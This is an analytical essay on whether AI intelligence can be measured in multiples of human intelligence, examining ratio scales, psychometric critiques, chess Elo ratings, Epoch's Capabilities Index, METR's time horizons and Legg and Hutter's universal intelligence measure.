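Early IQ scores were ratios. Testers divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a five-year-old who did as well as a typical ten-year-old scored 200. That score compares two ages, so it doesn't mean the child is twice as intelligent as other five-year-olds. The ratio also doesn't work for adults, since a typical 60-year-old doesn't do twice as well on the test as a typical 30-year-old.

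### The same ranking on different scales

Suppose that four AI systems appear one year apart and that each beats the one before it on a test of reasoning. If the order is all we know, any of these invented scales describes the results correctly:

| System | Scale A | Scale B | Scale C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| Second | 20 | 10 | 141 |
| Third | 30 | 100 | 173 |
| Fourth | 40 | 1,000 | 200 |

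The fourth system is four times as intelligent as the first on scale A, a thousand times on scale B and twice on scale C, although the systems are the same in every column. Changing the scale can change the multiple even when it keeps the order, so someone who has only a ranking can get any multiple they like by choosing the scale.

The apparent speed of progress also depends on the scale. Progress is steady on scale A, tenfold every year on scale B, and slowing on scale C. The singularity hypothesis predicts accelerating growth, so testing it requires more than a ranking. An interval scale is enough to show that each step is larger than the last, but hyperbolic growth is a claim about percentage rates, which can only be calculated on a scale with a true zero.

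Equal intervals don't determine how many times as intelligent one system is as another, either. Even if we had good evidence that the steps on scale A are equal, we could subtract 9.97 from every score and the steps would stay equal. The fourth system's score would then be 1,001 times the first's (30.03 against 0.03).

One way to get multiples is to use a scale that already has a zero, such as hours of work, money or a count of discoveries. Time horizons, for example, use working time. Elo ratings and item response theory assume a statistical model to turn wins or right answers into scores. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter instead define intelligence by a formula. Each method gives more information than a ranking, but different methods can give very different multiples for the same pair of systems.

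### Whether mental ability is a quantity

The psychologist Joel Michell thinks that measuring intelligence in multiples requires more than a true zero. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, Michell (1997) sets out the conditions an attribute must meet before anyone can measure it, based on those that the mathematician Otto Hölder published in 1901. Amounts of the attribute must add together the way lengths do. If one length is greater than another, the difference between them is itself a length, and two rods laid end to end span the same distance in either order. There must also be no gaps between the amounts. When an attribute has this structure, any amount of it is some multiple of any other, and measuring means finding or estimating that multiple.

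An attribute can be a quantity even if we can't directly observe its amounts being added. Nobody can lay two temperatures end to end, and the evidence that temperature is a quantity is indirect. But some evidence is needed, because an attribute might only have an order. *Thorndike's Credo* traces the opposite habit, assuming that everything can be measured, to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who wrote in 1918 that "All that exists, exists in some amount and can be measured".

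Michell finds that psychologists have built tests of mental ability without first investigating whether ability is a quantity. He partly blames Stevens, whose definition counts assigning numerals by any rule as measurement. In one university's psychology library, Michell found 44 books that defined measurement. Of these, 39 used some version of Stevens's definition, and none came close to the definition used in physics.

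If Michell's doubt is justified and levels of intelligence can only be ranked, there are no ratios between them to discover, and "a thousand times more intelligent" is neither true nor false. Claims about temperature ratios before Kelvin didn't have this problem, because temperatures had true ratios even when nobody knew where zero lay.

Some specialists in item response theory reply that they do test the assumption. They argue that because their models treat ability as a quantity, a model that fits people's answers is evidence that ability is one. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science*, responds that test makers usually discard the questions that fit badly. He argues that by discarding enough questions, they could build a test to fit any model, including one that assumes only that abilities can be ranked. This is a good reason to think the evidence is weak, but it doesn't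 show that ability is not a quantity. Michell would drop the charge of pathology against anyone who openly acknowledged that they were assuming ability is a quantity.

Louis Thurstone, one of the founders of mental testing, tried to find the zero point of intelligence. Both the average and the spread of children's test scores rise with age. He traced both curves back to the age at which the spread would vanish, and took this as the point of no intelligence. It fell in the last months before birth. Jensen reports that, on this scale, a newborn has about a tenth of the intelligence of a ten-year-old, who has about two thirds of the intelligence of a twenty-year-old. By these figures, an adult is about 15 times as intelligent as a newborn, so a machine at 100H would be further above an adult than an adult is above a newborn. Jensen doesn't trust the method, which assumes that the scores form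 an interval scale and that the test measures the same single trait at every age.

Jensen's own solution is to measure reaction time. In the simplest experiments, a person lifts a finger from a key when a light comes on, and the apparatus records the delay in milliseconds. Time has a true zero and equal units, so one person can be exactly twice as fast as another. Reaction times are also related to scores on intelligence tests. Jensen cites a large study in which reaction times predicted age at death better than IQ did, and IQ predicted nothing further once the researchers had allowed for reaction time.

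Reaction time gives psychology a ratio scale, but it is a scale of time. A correlation between speed and intelligence doesn't mean that a person who reacts in half the time is twice as intelligent. A light sensor wired to a switch performs the simplest reaction-time task tens of thousands of times as fast as a person, and nobody would call it intelligent. Jensen was comparing people, whose brains all work in much the same way, so reaction time may be a useful sign of intelligence among people but not outside that group.

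### Many abilities and no single size

Even if each mental ability could be measured perfectly, combining the measurements into a single number would still be a problem. Hernandez-Orallo (2017), a computer scientist who studies how to measure the abilities of humans, animals and machines, describes intelligence as "a conglomerate of behavioural features" in *Warning! Intelligence Not Included*. He argues that the animal kingdom offers no gold standard of intelligence, and that even "human-level" machine intelligence is a doubtful concept.

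A machine could be 1,000 times as good as a person at calculation, equally good at reading and a tenth as good at planning, with each ability measured on a true ratio scale. The ordinary average of the three ratios is about 334. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product, is about 4.6. If a job needs all three abilities and the weakest one limits performance, the machine is a tenth as good as the person at that job. All of these are reasonable summaries of the same machine.

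Psychologists can often use a single score to compare people's intelligence because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A single factor, known as g, captures much of what the tests have in common. Machines need not show the same pattern. A pocket calculator, for example, is far better than any human at long division but can do little besides arithmetic.

The objection is weaker against the most extreme forecasts than against moderate ones. If a machine were 1,000 times as good as a person at every ability, any average of those multiples would be 1,000. If it were better at everything by varying amounts, we could at least rank it above us without deciding how much each ability counts.

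Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, accept that intelligence is not one number but think this makes little difference. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet there is a clear gap between humans and chimpanzees, and a similar gap could open between machines and humans. A companion page, *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, notes that humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over the last thirty years and chimpanzees have won none. It treats "intelligence" as a label for something observed but not yet understood, like fire, which people could make and be burned by long before they knew any chemistry.

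The warning survives under this reply, because a machine that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion could be dangerous whether or not anybody could add its abilities together. But Yudkowsky and Soares give up any estimate of how large the gap will be, so they have no way to tell whether a given machine is a tenth of the way there or nearly there. The chimpanzee comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of intelligence. People with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years without any chemistry, so accumulated knowledge and cooperation must account for some of those achievements. And although the wide gap between chimpanzees and humans shows that such gaps are possible, it doesn't show that there is another one above us.

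Loosemore and Goertzel also settle for a qualitative notion of intelligence, but they still attach numbers to it. The qualitative notion is enough for their argument about bottlenecks, which requires only that machines become better researchers than people. It doesn't define the difference between 100H and 1,000H. They contrast a first AGI that takes five years to "double" its intelligence with one that takes two months, but they don't provide a scale on which intelligence could double.

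Claims that AI will be many times more intelligent than humans require a ratio scale, and the rate of discovery is the best candidate for one. Stevens classed counting as a ratio scale, so twice as many discoveries a year would be a true doubling. But deciding what to count is difficult, because someone has to judge how many minor results equal the theory of relativity.

### How much people differ

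Where true ratios are available, the spread among humans gives an idea of how large a factor of 100 is. The standard attempt is David Wechsler's *The Range of Human Capacities*, which first appeared in 1935 and again in 1952. Wechsler, who devised the best-known IQ tests, collected some ninety sets of measurements, on groups of about 200 to nearly 100,000 people. In each he ranked people by thousands and divided the value for the 999th person by the value for the 2nd, leaving out the two extremes as possible errors. William Stephenson's 1936 review of *The Range of Human Capacities* lists some of the results:

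| Capacity | Ratio of 999th to 2nd in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Height | 1.28 |
| Neck circumference | 1.53 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| Intelligence quotient | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| A hard learning task | 3.81 |

Wechsler concluded that people differ much less than we tend to think. The ratio is larger for more complex abilities, but even for the learning task it is below four. It would take about three and a half steps, each as large as that whole range, to reach a factor of 100, and just over five to reach 1,000.

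Some of Wechsler's ratios don't pass Stevens's test. His ratio of 1.04 for body temperature must come from Celsius or Fahrenheit readings, and in kelvins it would be below 1.01. His ratio for IQ also depends on the scale. On an exact bell curve, the two people he compares would have IQs of about 57 and 143, a ratio of 2.5, but on the SAT scale they would score about 212 and 788, a ratio of 3.7.

Stephenson, also a psychologist, objected that the ratios depend on the "units of amount". He cited an intelligence test that University College London gave to about 400 applicants a year. The corresponding scores were 50 and 400, a ratio of 8, and he thought a longer test taken by a wider range of people could push the ratio into the hundreds. He was right that counting correct answers doesn't yield a natural ratio. The objection is weaker for card sorting, which is measured in cards and seconds.

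Another criticism concerns the word "capacity". In *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, on the Genetics and Human Agency site, the psychologist Eric Turkheimer points out that the capacity of a car's boot is what it can hold, not the number of suitcases in it today. Wechsler measured what people could do at the time, which may be far from what they could learn to do, and practice might narrow or widen the ranges he found.

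Scientific output varies far more. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka found that the number of authors with a given number of papers falls roughly with the square of that number. For every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 have two, 11 have three and one has ten. If 1,000 authors were ranked from fewest papers to most, this rule would give the 2nd a single paper and the 999th about 300. Few scientists work long enough to write that many, and a count of papers also reflects funding, assistants and reputation. Even so, some scientists publish 100 times as many papers as others, a ratio far outside the human range on Wechsler's measures.

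Both findings could be true. Wechsler believed that a genius has only slightly more capacity than other very able people, but that this slight advantage leads to vast differences in what they produce. The physicist William Shockley suggested a mechanism in 1957. To publish a paper, a scientist must do several things well, such as finding a good problem, recognising a result and writing it up. If there are eight such requirements and their effects multiply, someone who is 50 per cent better at each will publish about 25 times as much. By the same arithmetic, a machine 2.4 times as good as a person at each of the eight would produce roughly 1,000 times as much, although 2.4 is only the ratio Wechsler found between a heavy person and a light one. If the eight contributions added up instead of multiplying, the machine would produce only 2.4 times as much.

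## Scales built from test and game performance

Chess has had a numerical scale of skill since the 1960s, and computers overtook the best humans on that scale about twenty years ago. If "a hundred times better than a person" has a clear meaning in any field, it should have one in chess.

### Elo ratings

The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed for chess, predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A win is worth one point and a draw half a point. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

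E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

When two players have equal ratings, D is zero and each can expect half a point. The odds, E / (1 − E), are the player's expected score divided by the opponent's, and under the formula they equal 10^(D/400). A lead of 400 rating points therefore means odds of 10 to 1, 800 means 100 to 1, and 1,200 means 1,000 to 1. A player who leads by 800 rating points should score about 99 points in every 100 games.

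A lead of 800 points on this scale corresponds to odds of 100 to 1, whether it is between two club players or two grandmasters. Dividing one rating by another is meaningless. A player rated 2800 has twice the rating of one rated 1400, but the formula gives the stronger player odds of about 3,200 to 1.

A player's rating rises when they score more than the formula predicts and falls when they score less. Magnus Carlsen still led the human list in December 2026 with 2804, his lowest rating since 2010, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). He had just lost 22 points at a tournament in Budapest, where he won one game and drew nine, as Delo's *Nalašč se je izognil dvoboju proti tekmici* reported. At his level, the international federation changes a rating by ten points for each point scored above or below the prediction. Carlsen scored 5.5, so his predicted score must have been about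 7.7, which implies that his opponents were rated some 200 points below him. He then skipped his last standard game, because a forfeit doesn't affect a rating and a loss might have dropped him from first place. Delo also notes that players keep their points through years of inactivity and that the reigning world champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, ranked only 27th. So even within one pool of players, a rating is an estimate based on the games people choose to play.

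### The gap between the best engine and the best human

The strongest chess programs, or engines, play one another in separate pools with their own rating lists. Subtracting Carlsen's 2804 from three ratings of Stockfish, a free engine that has led the field for years, gives three different answers:

| Rating list | Stockfish's rating | Lead over Carlsen | Odds by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCEC, an engine championship (Chessdom) | 3707 | 903 | about 180 to 1 |
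| Chess324 (Banks) | 3829 | 1,025 | about 365 to 1 |
| Fischer Random (Banks) | 4093 | 1,289 | about 1,670 to 1 |

The first rating, from Chessdom's *New record*, is for an earlier version of the engine. The other two, from Banks (2026), *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, are both for Stockfish 18, playing two chess variants that rearrange some of the pieces at the start. These two ratings differ by 264 points, though each has a margin of error below ten points.

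The margins are small because they describe only how well an engine's rating fits the others on its list. The formula uses the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every engine on a list would leave its predictions unchanged. Only games between engines and people could establish how engine ratings compare with human ratings, and serious matches on equal terms largely ended after the engine Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 in 2006. An engine's rating also applies only to a particular computer and amount of thinking time. Banks advises readers to compare several lists before judging how strong an engine is.

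A new match could hardly settle the matter, because telling the two odds apart would take thousands of games. At odds of 180 to 1, Carlsen would draw about eleven games in a thousand, and at 1,670 to 1 he would draw about one.

We can safely conclude only that the engine's lead is large, probably between two and a little over three orders of magnitude in odds. Loosemore and Goertzel name the same range for general intelligence. Chess engines have been in or near that range for years without taking control of anything, as we would expect of systems that can only play chess.

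The formula also assumes that odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 10 to 1 and B beats C at 10 to 1, A should beat C at 100 to 1. Any estimate of a very large lead depends on this assumption, since nobody plays enough games against far weaker opponents to check it.

### Draws, handicaps and time

Most players believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly. If so, there is a limit to how far any engine's Elo rating can exceed that of a very good one. Suppose an engine draws half its games against a perfect opponent and loses the rest. The perfect opponent scores 75 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of 191 Elo points, and no gain in intelligence could increase that lead.

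Games between today's engines already show the effect. Schröder's *Diary STC rating list* reports 27,000 games between a January 2026 version of Stockfish and other strong engines. Stockfish won 8,937, drew 16,705 and lost 1,358. Its score of 64 per cent implies a lead of about 100 points over its average opponent. But it won more than six times as many games as it lost, and leaving out the draws would raise that lead to about 327 points.

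Recent Stockfish releases show a similar contrast. Stockfish 19 gains up to 44 Elo points over version 18, which is odds of only 1.3 to 1, but its developers say it wins more than three times as many game pairs as it loses. (In a pair, the engines play the same opening twice and swap colours.) For version 18, they reported a gain of up to 46 points and four times as many pairs won as lost, although odds of 4 to 1 would normally mean a gain of 241 points.

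Some engine testers therefore prefer to count only wins and losses. A contributor to the forum thread *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* calls this system "WILO" and says that it stops gains from shrinking as engines get more time to calculate. He adds that ordinary ratings can approximate this if testers start from openings on the border between a win and a draw and then double the gain. Both systems are sensible, but the choice between them can triple the measured lead in the same set of games.

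Handicap games measure the gap by how large an advantage a human needs to beat an engine. In 2016 the engine Komodo gave Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, small advantages such as an extra pawn and still won their match 2.5–1.5. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon started with an extra knight and beat Komodo 5–1. Six games are a small sample, but the knight was evidently enough to reverse odds that would otherwise have been hundreds to one against him. Engines trained specifically for handicap games have since done much better against strong players. Ordinary ratings don't measure that skill, which includes setting traps for a fallible opponent instead of playing the objectively best move.

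Time is another possible handicap. Stockfish's developers estimated in 2020 that version 11, on an ordinary four-core processor, could play the human champion on level terms with a thousandth of his thinking time, or about seven seconds to his two hours. The estimate didn't come from a match, but its meaning is clear and it is testable. The factor of 1,000 is a ratio of thinking times for equal play, and it doesn't mean that the engine's moves are a thousand times better when both sides have two hours.

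### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Tests of AI systems use a close relative of the Elo formula. In item response theory, which exam boards and the makers of IQ tests also use, a question takes the place of the opponent. The chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the ability of the person or system, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates those who can answer it from those who can't. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50 per cent. The odds of a correct answer are e^(a(θ − b)), so each one-unit increase in ability multiplies the odds by e^a, which is fixed for a given question.

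The research group Epoch AI applies this to whole benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For its Epoch Capabilities Index, it assigns every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty and a slope, choosing the values that best reproduce a large table of published scores. The method works even when some scores are missing, which matters because no single benchmark covers the whole period. GPT-4 would fail almost every question on the hardest tests of 2026, and the newest models answer nearly every question correctly on the tests of 2023. Models from the years between did moderately well on both, so their scores link the older results to the newer ones. Genewein and colleagues call this "benchmark stitching" and consider it a sound basis for extrapolating capabilities, at least compared with following one benchmark until it saturates.

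Only differences between the scores are meaningful. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves θ − b unchanged, so the predicted test results stay the same. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. The data therefore don't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit. Epoch set both by convention, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

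Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4, from March 2023, a score of 125.8 and OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, a score of 142.3. The newest leader, GPT-6 Astra, reached 167 in September 2026, which is 1.33 times GPT-4's score. If Epoch had set its two reference models at 30 and 50, GPT-6 Astra would score 67 and GPT-4 25.8, a ratio of 2.6.

The number of index points needed to multiply the odds by 100 differs from one benchmark to another. For example, a model might score 10 per cent on two hypothetical benchmarks, one with a slope of 0.15 per index point and the other with a slope of 0.05. A gain of 30 points multiplies the odds by about 90 on the first, raising the score to 91 per cent, but by only 4.5 on the second, raising the score to 33 per cent. Elo, by contrast, is designed so that a given gain in points always multiplies the odds by the same factor.

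The index can support a claim about pace. Epoch found that the top score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. Its later estimate, with data to the beginning of September 2026, was 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress on this scale sped up once and has since been close to steady. That is some evidence against continuous acceleration, provided a point near the top of the index represents as large an improvement as a point near the bottom. This is an assumption of the model, and Michell's complaint about untested assumptions in mental testing applies here too.

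The index also compares models only with one another. To place people on it, somebody would have to give them the same benchmarks, and the result would depend heavily on who took them. A chemist and a programmer would get very different scores on a mix of chemistry and programming tests.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit group that tests AI systems, measures performance in units of human working time. It introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and time skilled people doing them, or estimate the time where they have no measurements. They then give the same tasks to an AI system and fit a curve to its successes and failures. In a simple form, the odds that the system completes a task are

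odds = (h / t)^β

where t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are even, so h is the length of task that the system completes half the time. This is again the logistic formula, with the logarithm of the task's length as its difficulty. The horizon doesn't describe how long the system itself takes, which is often far less than a person would need.

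In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at one hour and GPT-5's at 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. METR's last clear record was "at least 16 hours", for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview added to its chart in May 2026. The doubling time since 2024 was 89 days in the January table, but later estimates by others were closer to four months.

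Time is measured on a ratio scale, so one horizon can be a true multiple of another. A hundred times the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 would be 1,200 hours, or about seven months of full-time work. A thousand times would be six years. The ratio measures the increase in the length of tasks that a system can finish with the same reliability.

That reliability is too low for most practical purposes, and requiring a higher one shortens the horizon considerably. Suppose a system has a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours and an 80 per cent horizon one fifth as long, about 2.4 hours. By the formula, it would reach 99 per cent reliability only on tasks of about three and a half minutes. The system would be 200 times as capable as GPT-4 by the usual measure, but the tasks it could finish 99 per cent of the time would be no longer than those GPT-4 finished half the time.

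Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested a simple explanation of such curves in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). If a system has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its success rate halves each time the task grows by one horizon. A system with a one-hour horizon would complete a two-hour task a quarter of the time and a ten-hour task about once in a thousand attempts. In this model, a hundredfold longer horizon means a hundredfold lower rate of fatal mistakes. That would also be a real multiple, but it would measure dependability, so a careful but unimaginative worker could have a very long horizon.

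METR's estimates become unreliable for very capable systems, which are the ones they would have to measure to support the claim about superintelligence. *Time Horizon 1.1* uses 228 tasks, only 31 of which take a skilled person eight hours or more. Once a system completes most of these 31, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is near or beyond the end of the data. The estimate then depends on a few results and on the assumed shape of the curve. METR first estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. A correction to the fitting method in March 2026 lowered recent estimates by up to 20 per cent. METR now regards any value above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks.

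Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. To time one person on a seven-month project, METR would have to pay seven months' wages, and it would need several people and many projects to get a useful average. Long projects also involve colleagues, changing instructions and results that no program can score, whereas most of METR's tasks have a clear goal and an automatic check.

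Comparing AI systems with humans is harder still. Dividing one system's horizon by another's is easy, but a system can be 100 times as capable as a person on this scale only if the person also has a horizon, and people don't have an obvious one. A task's length is the time that successful people take to finish it, so every task with a measured length is one that some person has finished. A given engineer will fail at many long tasks, and one could fit a curve to those failures, but the result would depend on the engineer, the pay and how soon people are allowed to give up. METR's values therefore show that AI systems have improved enormously over earlier AI systems, but not how many times better than people they are.

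### The same progress on two scales

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to about 12 hours, a factor of a little over 200, or 2.3 orders of magnitude. Over the same three years, the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 30 points, from 126 to roughly 156.

Somebody who wants to show that AI has already grown by two orders of magnitude can cite the first figure, while a sceptic can say that the same models' scores rose by less than a quarter. The measurements are compatible because the index is roughly the logarithm of the horizon. Between these two models, a rise of 13 points on the index corresponded to a tenfold longer horizon, and about four points to a doubling. At that rate, GPT-6 Astra's 167 points would correspond to a horizon of nearly 90 hours, far outside the range METR considers measurable.

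Genewein and colleagues ask whether capabilities will grow linearly or exponentially as effective compute keeps growing exponentially, and conclude that either is possible, or anything in between. Part of this uncertainty is about progress itself, which might slow for lack of data or money. The rest comes from the choice of scale, since the same progress would be linear on the index, at a steady 14 points a year, and exponential in the time horizon.

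The time horizon is more useful for questions about work, because employers pay for work by the hour. A firm deciding whether to give a two-day job to a machine learns more from a horizon in hours than from a score of 156. But that doesn't make time the natural unit of intelligence.

### Rarity among people

Another approach compares a machine with people by how many of them could do what it does. In 2025, Hernandez-Orallo, who has doubted that "human-level" machine intelligence is a clear idea, and his colleagues developed scales that rate tasks by how much ability they demand. The levels are tied to how rare success would be in the human population. The scales rate different abilities separately, so a system gets a profile instead of one score.

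On a base-ten scale of this kind, one person in ten could do a level 1 task, one in a thousand could do a level 3 task, and one in a million could do a level 6 task. A system's level is the highest at which it usually succeeds. A factor of 100 is a difference of two levels, which means that only a hundredth as many people could match the system.

This avoids a weakness of most benchmarks, whose "human baseline" may be a few graduate students or online workers paid a small amount. It also gives multiples a clear meaning, but they are multiples of rarity, which is a poor measure of how large an ability is, as Wechsler's narrow ranges show.

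The levels also change when human abilities change. Reading a page of text was a rare skill in 1500 and is common now, so its level has fallen although the task is the same. A machine that read equally well throughout that time would have lost most of its rating.

The scale also stops where superintelligence is supposed to begin. With 8.2 billion people alive, a task that only one of them can do is at about level 9.9, and a task that nobody can do has no level. Levels above 9.9 would have the same problem as an IQ of 1,000, which shows that a machine ranks first but not by how much.

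### The distance between a median and a top expert

Some forecasters measure how far an AI surpasses the best human in units of the gap between typical and top human performers. The takeoff forecast published with *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, places a "superintelligent AI researcher" above the best researcher at a leading AI company by twice the gap between that researcher and a typical one. The successor model, released in December 2025 by Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, extends the idea to intelligence in general. In that model, artificial superintelligence (ASI) exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

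This definition improves on Chalmers's comparison with a mouse, because people can at least observe the difference between a median professional and a top one. It also allows for fields in which experts barely differ. But "twice the gap" can be read in two ways, which describe machines of very different ability.

Suppose the best researcher produces four times as much as the median one, and the machine is two more such gaps above the best. If the gap is a difference of three units, the median researcher produces one unit, the best produces four, and the machine produces ten, or 2.5 times as much as the best researcher. If the gap is a ratio of four, the machine produces 4 × 4 = 16 times as much as the best researcher.

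| Best expert's output, as a multiple of the median's | Machine against best expert, gap as a difference | Machine against best expert, gap as a ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 16 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 100 |
| 32 | 2.9 | about 1,000 |

On the first reading, the machine can never reach three times the best expert's productivity, however widely experts differ. On the second, it is 100 times as productive as the best expert only where that expert is ten times as productive as the median, and 1,000 times only where the best is more than 30 times as productive as the median. Differences of that size occur in Lotka's counts of papers but not in Wechsler's measurements. Accepting the AI Futures Project's definition of ASI therefore does not commit someone to a machine orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, although in some fields the definition would imply one.

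The ratio reading fits research better, because a forecaster cares how much faster a better researcher makes progress. But the quantity is then research output per person or per experiment, which has to be measured separately. The gap is only a convenient way to state how far to extrapolate.

### Which scales allow a multiple

| Scale | What a factor of 100 means | Does the scale include humans? |
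|---|---|---|
| Elo | Odds of 100 to 1 in points scored, an 800-point lead | Yes, but in a separate pool |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Nothing for the index as a whole | Only if people take the benchmarks |
| METR's time horizon | Tasks that take people 100 times as long, at the same success rate | Only as the measure of task length |
| Rarity in the population | A hundredth as many people can do the task | Yes, up to the best person alive |
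| Gap between median and top experts | Depends on what the experts produce and on whether gaps add or multiply | Yes, as the unit |

Each multiple in the middle column is a multiple of odds, working time, rarity or output, not of intelligence. To conclude from any of them that an AI is "100 times more intelligent", one must also assume that intelligence is proportional to that quantity. The test results can't establish this, because they are equally consistent with intelligence being proportional to the quantity's logarithm.

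A forecaster can avoid the difficulty by naming the quantity, for example by predicting that "by 2030 an AI system will complete half of all software projects that take a skilled person six years." This prediction is bold, since six years is a thousand times the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, but it is testable. It doesn't specify whether the system would do this by thinking more deeply, making fewer mistakes or trying many approaches at once.

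## Formal measures and the upper limits of intelligence

A benchmark or a chess rating measures performance on tasks that somebody chose. Several theorists have tried to avoid that choice by defining intelligence mathematically, for any agent and any task. People who model an intelligence explosion need such a definition. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) finds it "remarkably unclear" what the growing quantity in their equations should represent. Some modellers use the computational efficiency of AI systems instead, but Ord points out that this describes an explosion of machine labour, not of intelligence.

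### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, compared definitions of intelligence by well-known psychologists and condensed them into one: intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that takes actions and receives observations and rewards in return. An environment is whatever responds to those actions, which could be a game of noughts and crosses or a whole simulated world. Its rules for giving rewards determine the goal. The agent's score is

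Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent and Υ (upsilon) is its intelligence.
- μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer program can generate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, which is never more than 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates the environment.

Each extra bit of program halves an environment's weight, so one that needs ten more bits than another counts about a thousandth as much. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth is 58. The correct answer on an IQ test is 10, so IQ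 tests also reward a preference for simplicity.

Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of one, two and three bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that collects the full reward in the third environment and nothing in the others would score 0.125, while a generalist that collects half the reward in each would score 0.4375. By the same reasoning, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, has a very low universal intelligence.

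The highest possible score in this example is 0.875, only twice the generalist's score. The full measure also has a maximum, because no environment gives a total reward above 1 and the weights add up to no more than 1. AIXI, an agent Hutter had already defined, reaches that maximum. It considers every computable environment consistent with its observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI's top score is expected, because *Universal Intelligence* (2007), a longer paper on the same measure, explains that the measure derives from an ordering of agents with AIXI at the top.

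If a person scores h and AIXI scores M, nothing can be more than M/h times as intelligent as that person. If M were 0.9, a machine could be at most three times as intelligent as a person who scored 0.3. It could be 1,000 times as intelligent as people only if they scored 0.0009 or less. Nobody knows what people would score. Legg and Hutter expect a human to do well in extremely simple environments but say that only experiments could settle how well people do in complex ones. No program can calculate K for every environment, so any real test would have to use an approximation.

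The choice of zero point is also a problem. One natural convention sets the weights so that an agent acting at random scores exactly one half. Since every score is below 1, no agent could then be twice as intelligent as one acting at random. We could subtract the half to count only what an agent achieves beyond chance. A person who scored 0.5004 and a machine that scored 0.9 would then differ by a factor of 1,000 instead of 1.8.

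No computer can carry out AIXI's calculation, so it is not a design for a machine. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, treat it as the end point of a continuum that real systems can approach. Programs that approximate AIXI improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts to keep improving steadily. AIXI is also the best agent only on average, and a more specialised program may beat it on a narrow set of tests.

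### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program for a task depends on the computer and programming language used. The chess environment would take a few bits in a language with a built-in command for chess, but might take thousands in another. Theorists must therefore choose a reference machine before they can calculate K. Switching machines changes the length of any shortest program by no more than a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator between the two. This is harmless for many purposes, but a difference of ten bits changes an environment's weight a thousandfold, and Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the relative scores of agents could change with the machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided the reference machines were simple.

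Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be. They describe an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to full reward forever ("heaven") or to no reward ever ("hell"), and they choose the weights so that this environment has at least 99.9 per cent of the total. Every agent that begins with the right action scores above 0.999, and every agent that begins with the wrong one scores below 0.001. Two agents that are identical except for their first move therefore differ in measured intelligence by a factor of about 1,000, and swapping which action leads to heaven would reverse their ranking.

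Their general results are just as damaging. Any strategy that a computer can follow, including doing nothing, gets almost the highest possible score under some reference machine. An AIXI built for one machine can score close to the lowest possible on another. This can happen when its starting assumptions make it nearly certain that any departure from a fixed routine will end all future reward. It then never departs from the routine, so it never discovers the mistake.

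A machine can be badly biased without being very different from an ordinary one. The machine with heaven and hell, for example, can run any ordinary program by adding about ten bits to it. Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and it would be unfair to judge the measure only by its worst cases, but no one has found a principled way to identify the natural machines. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine leaves open which machine should be the standard.

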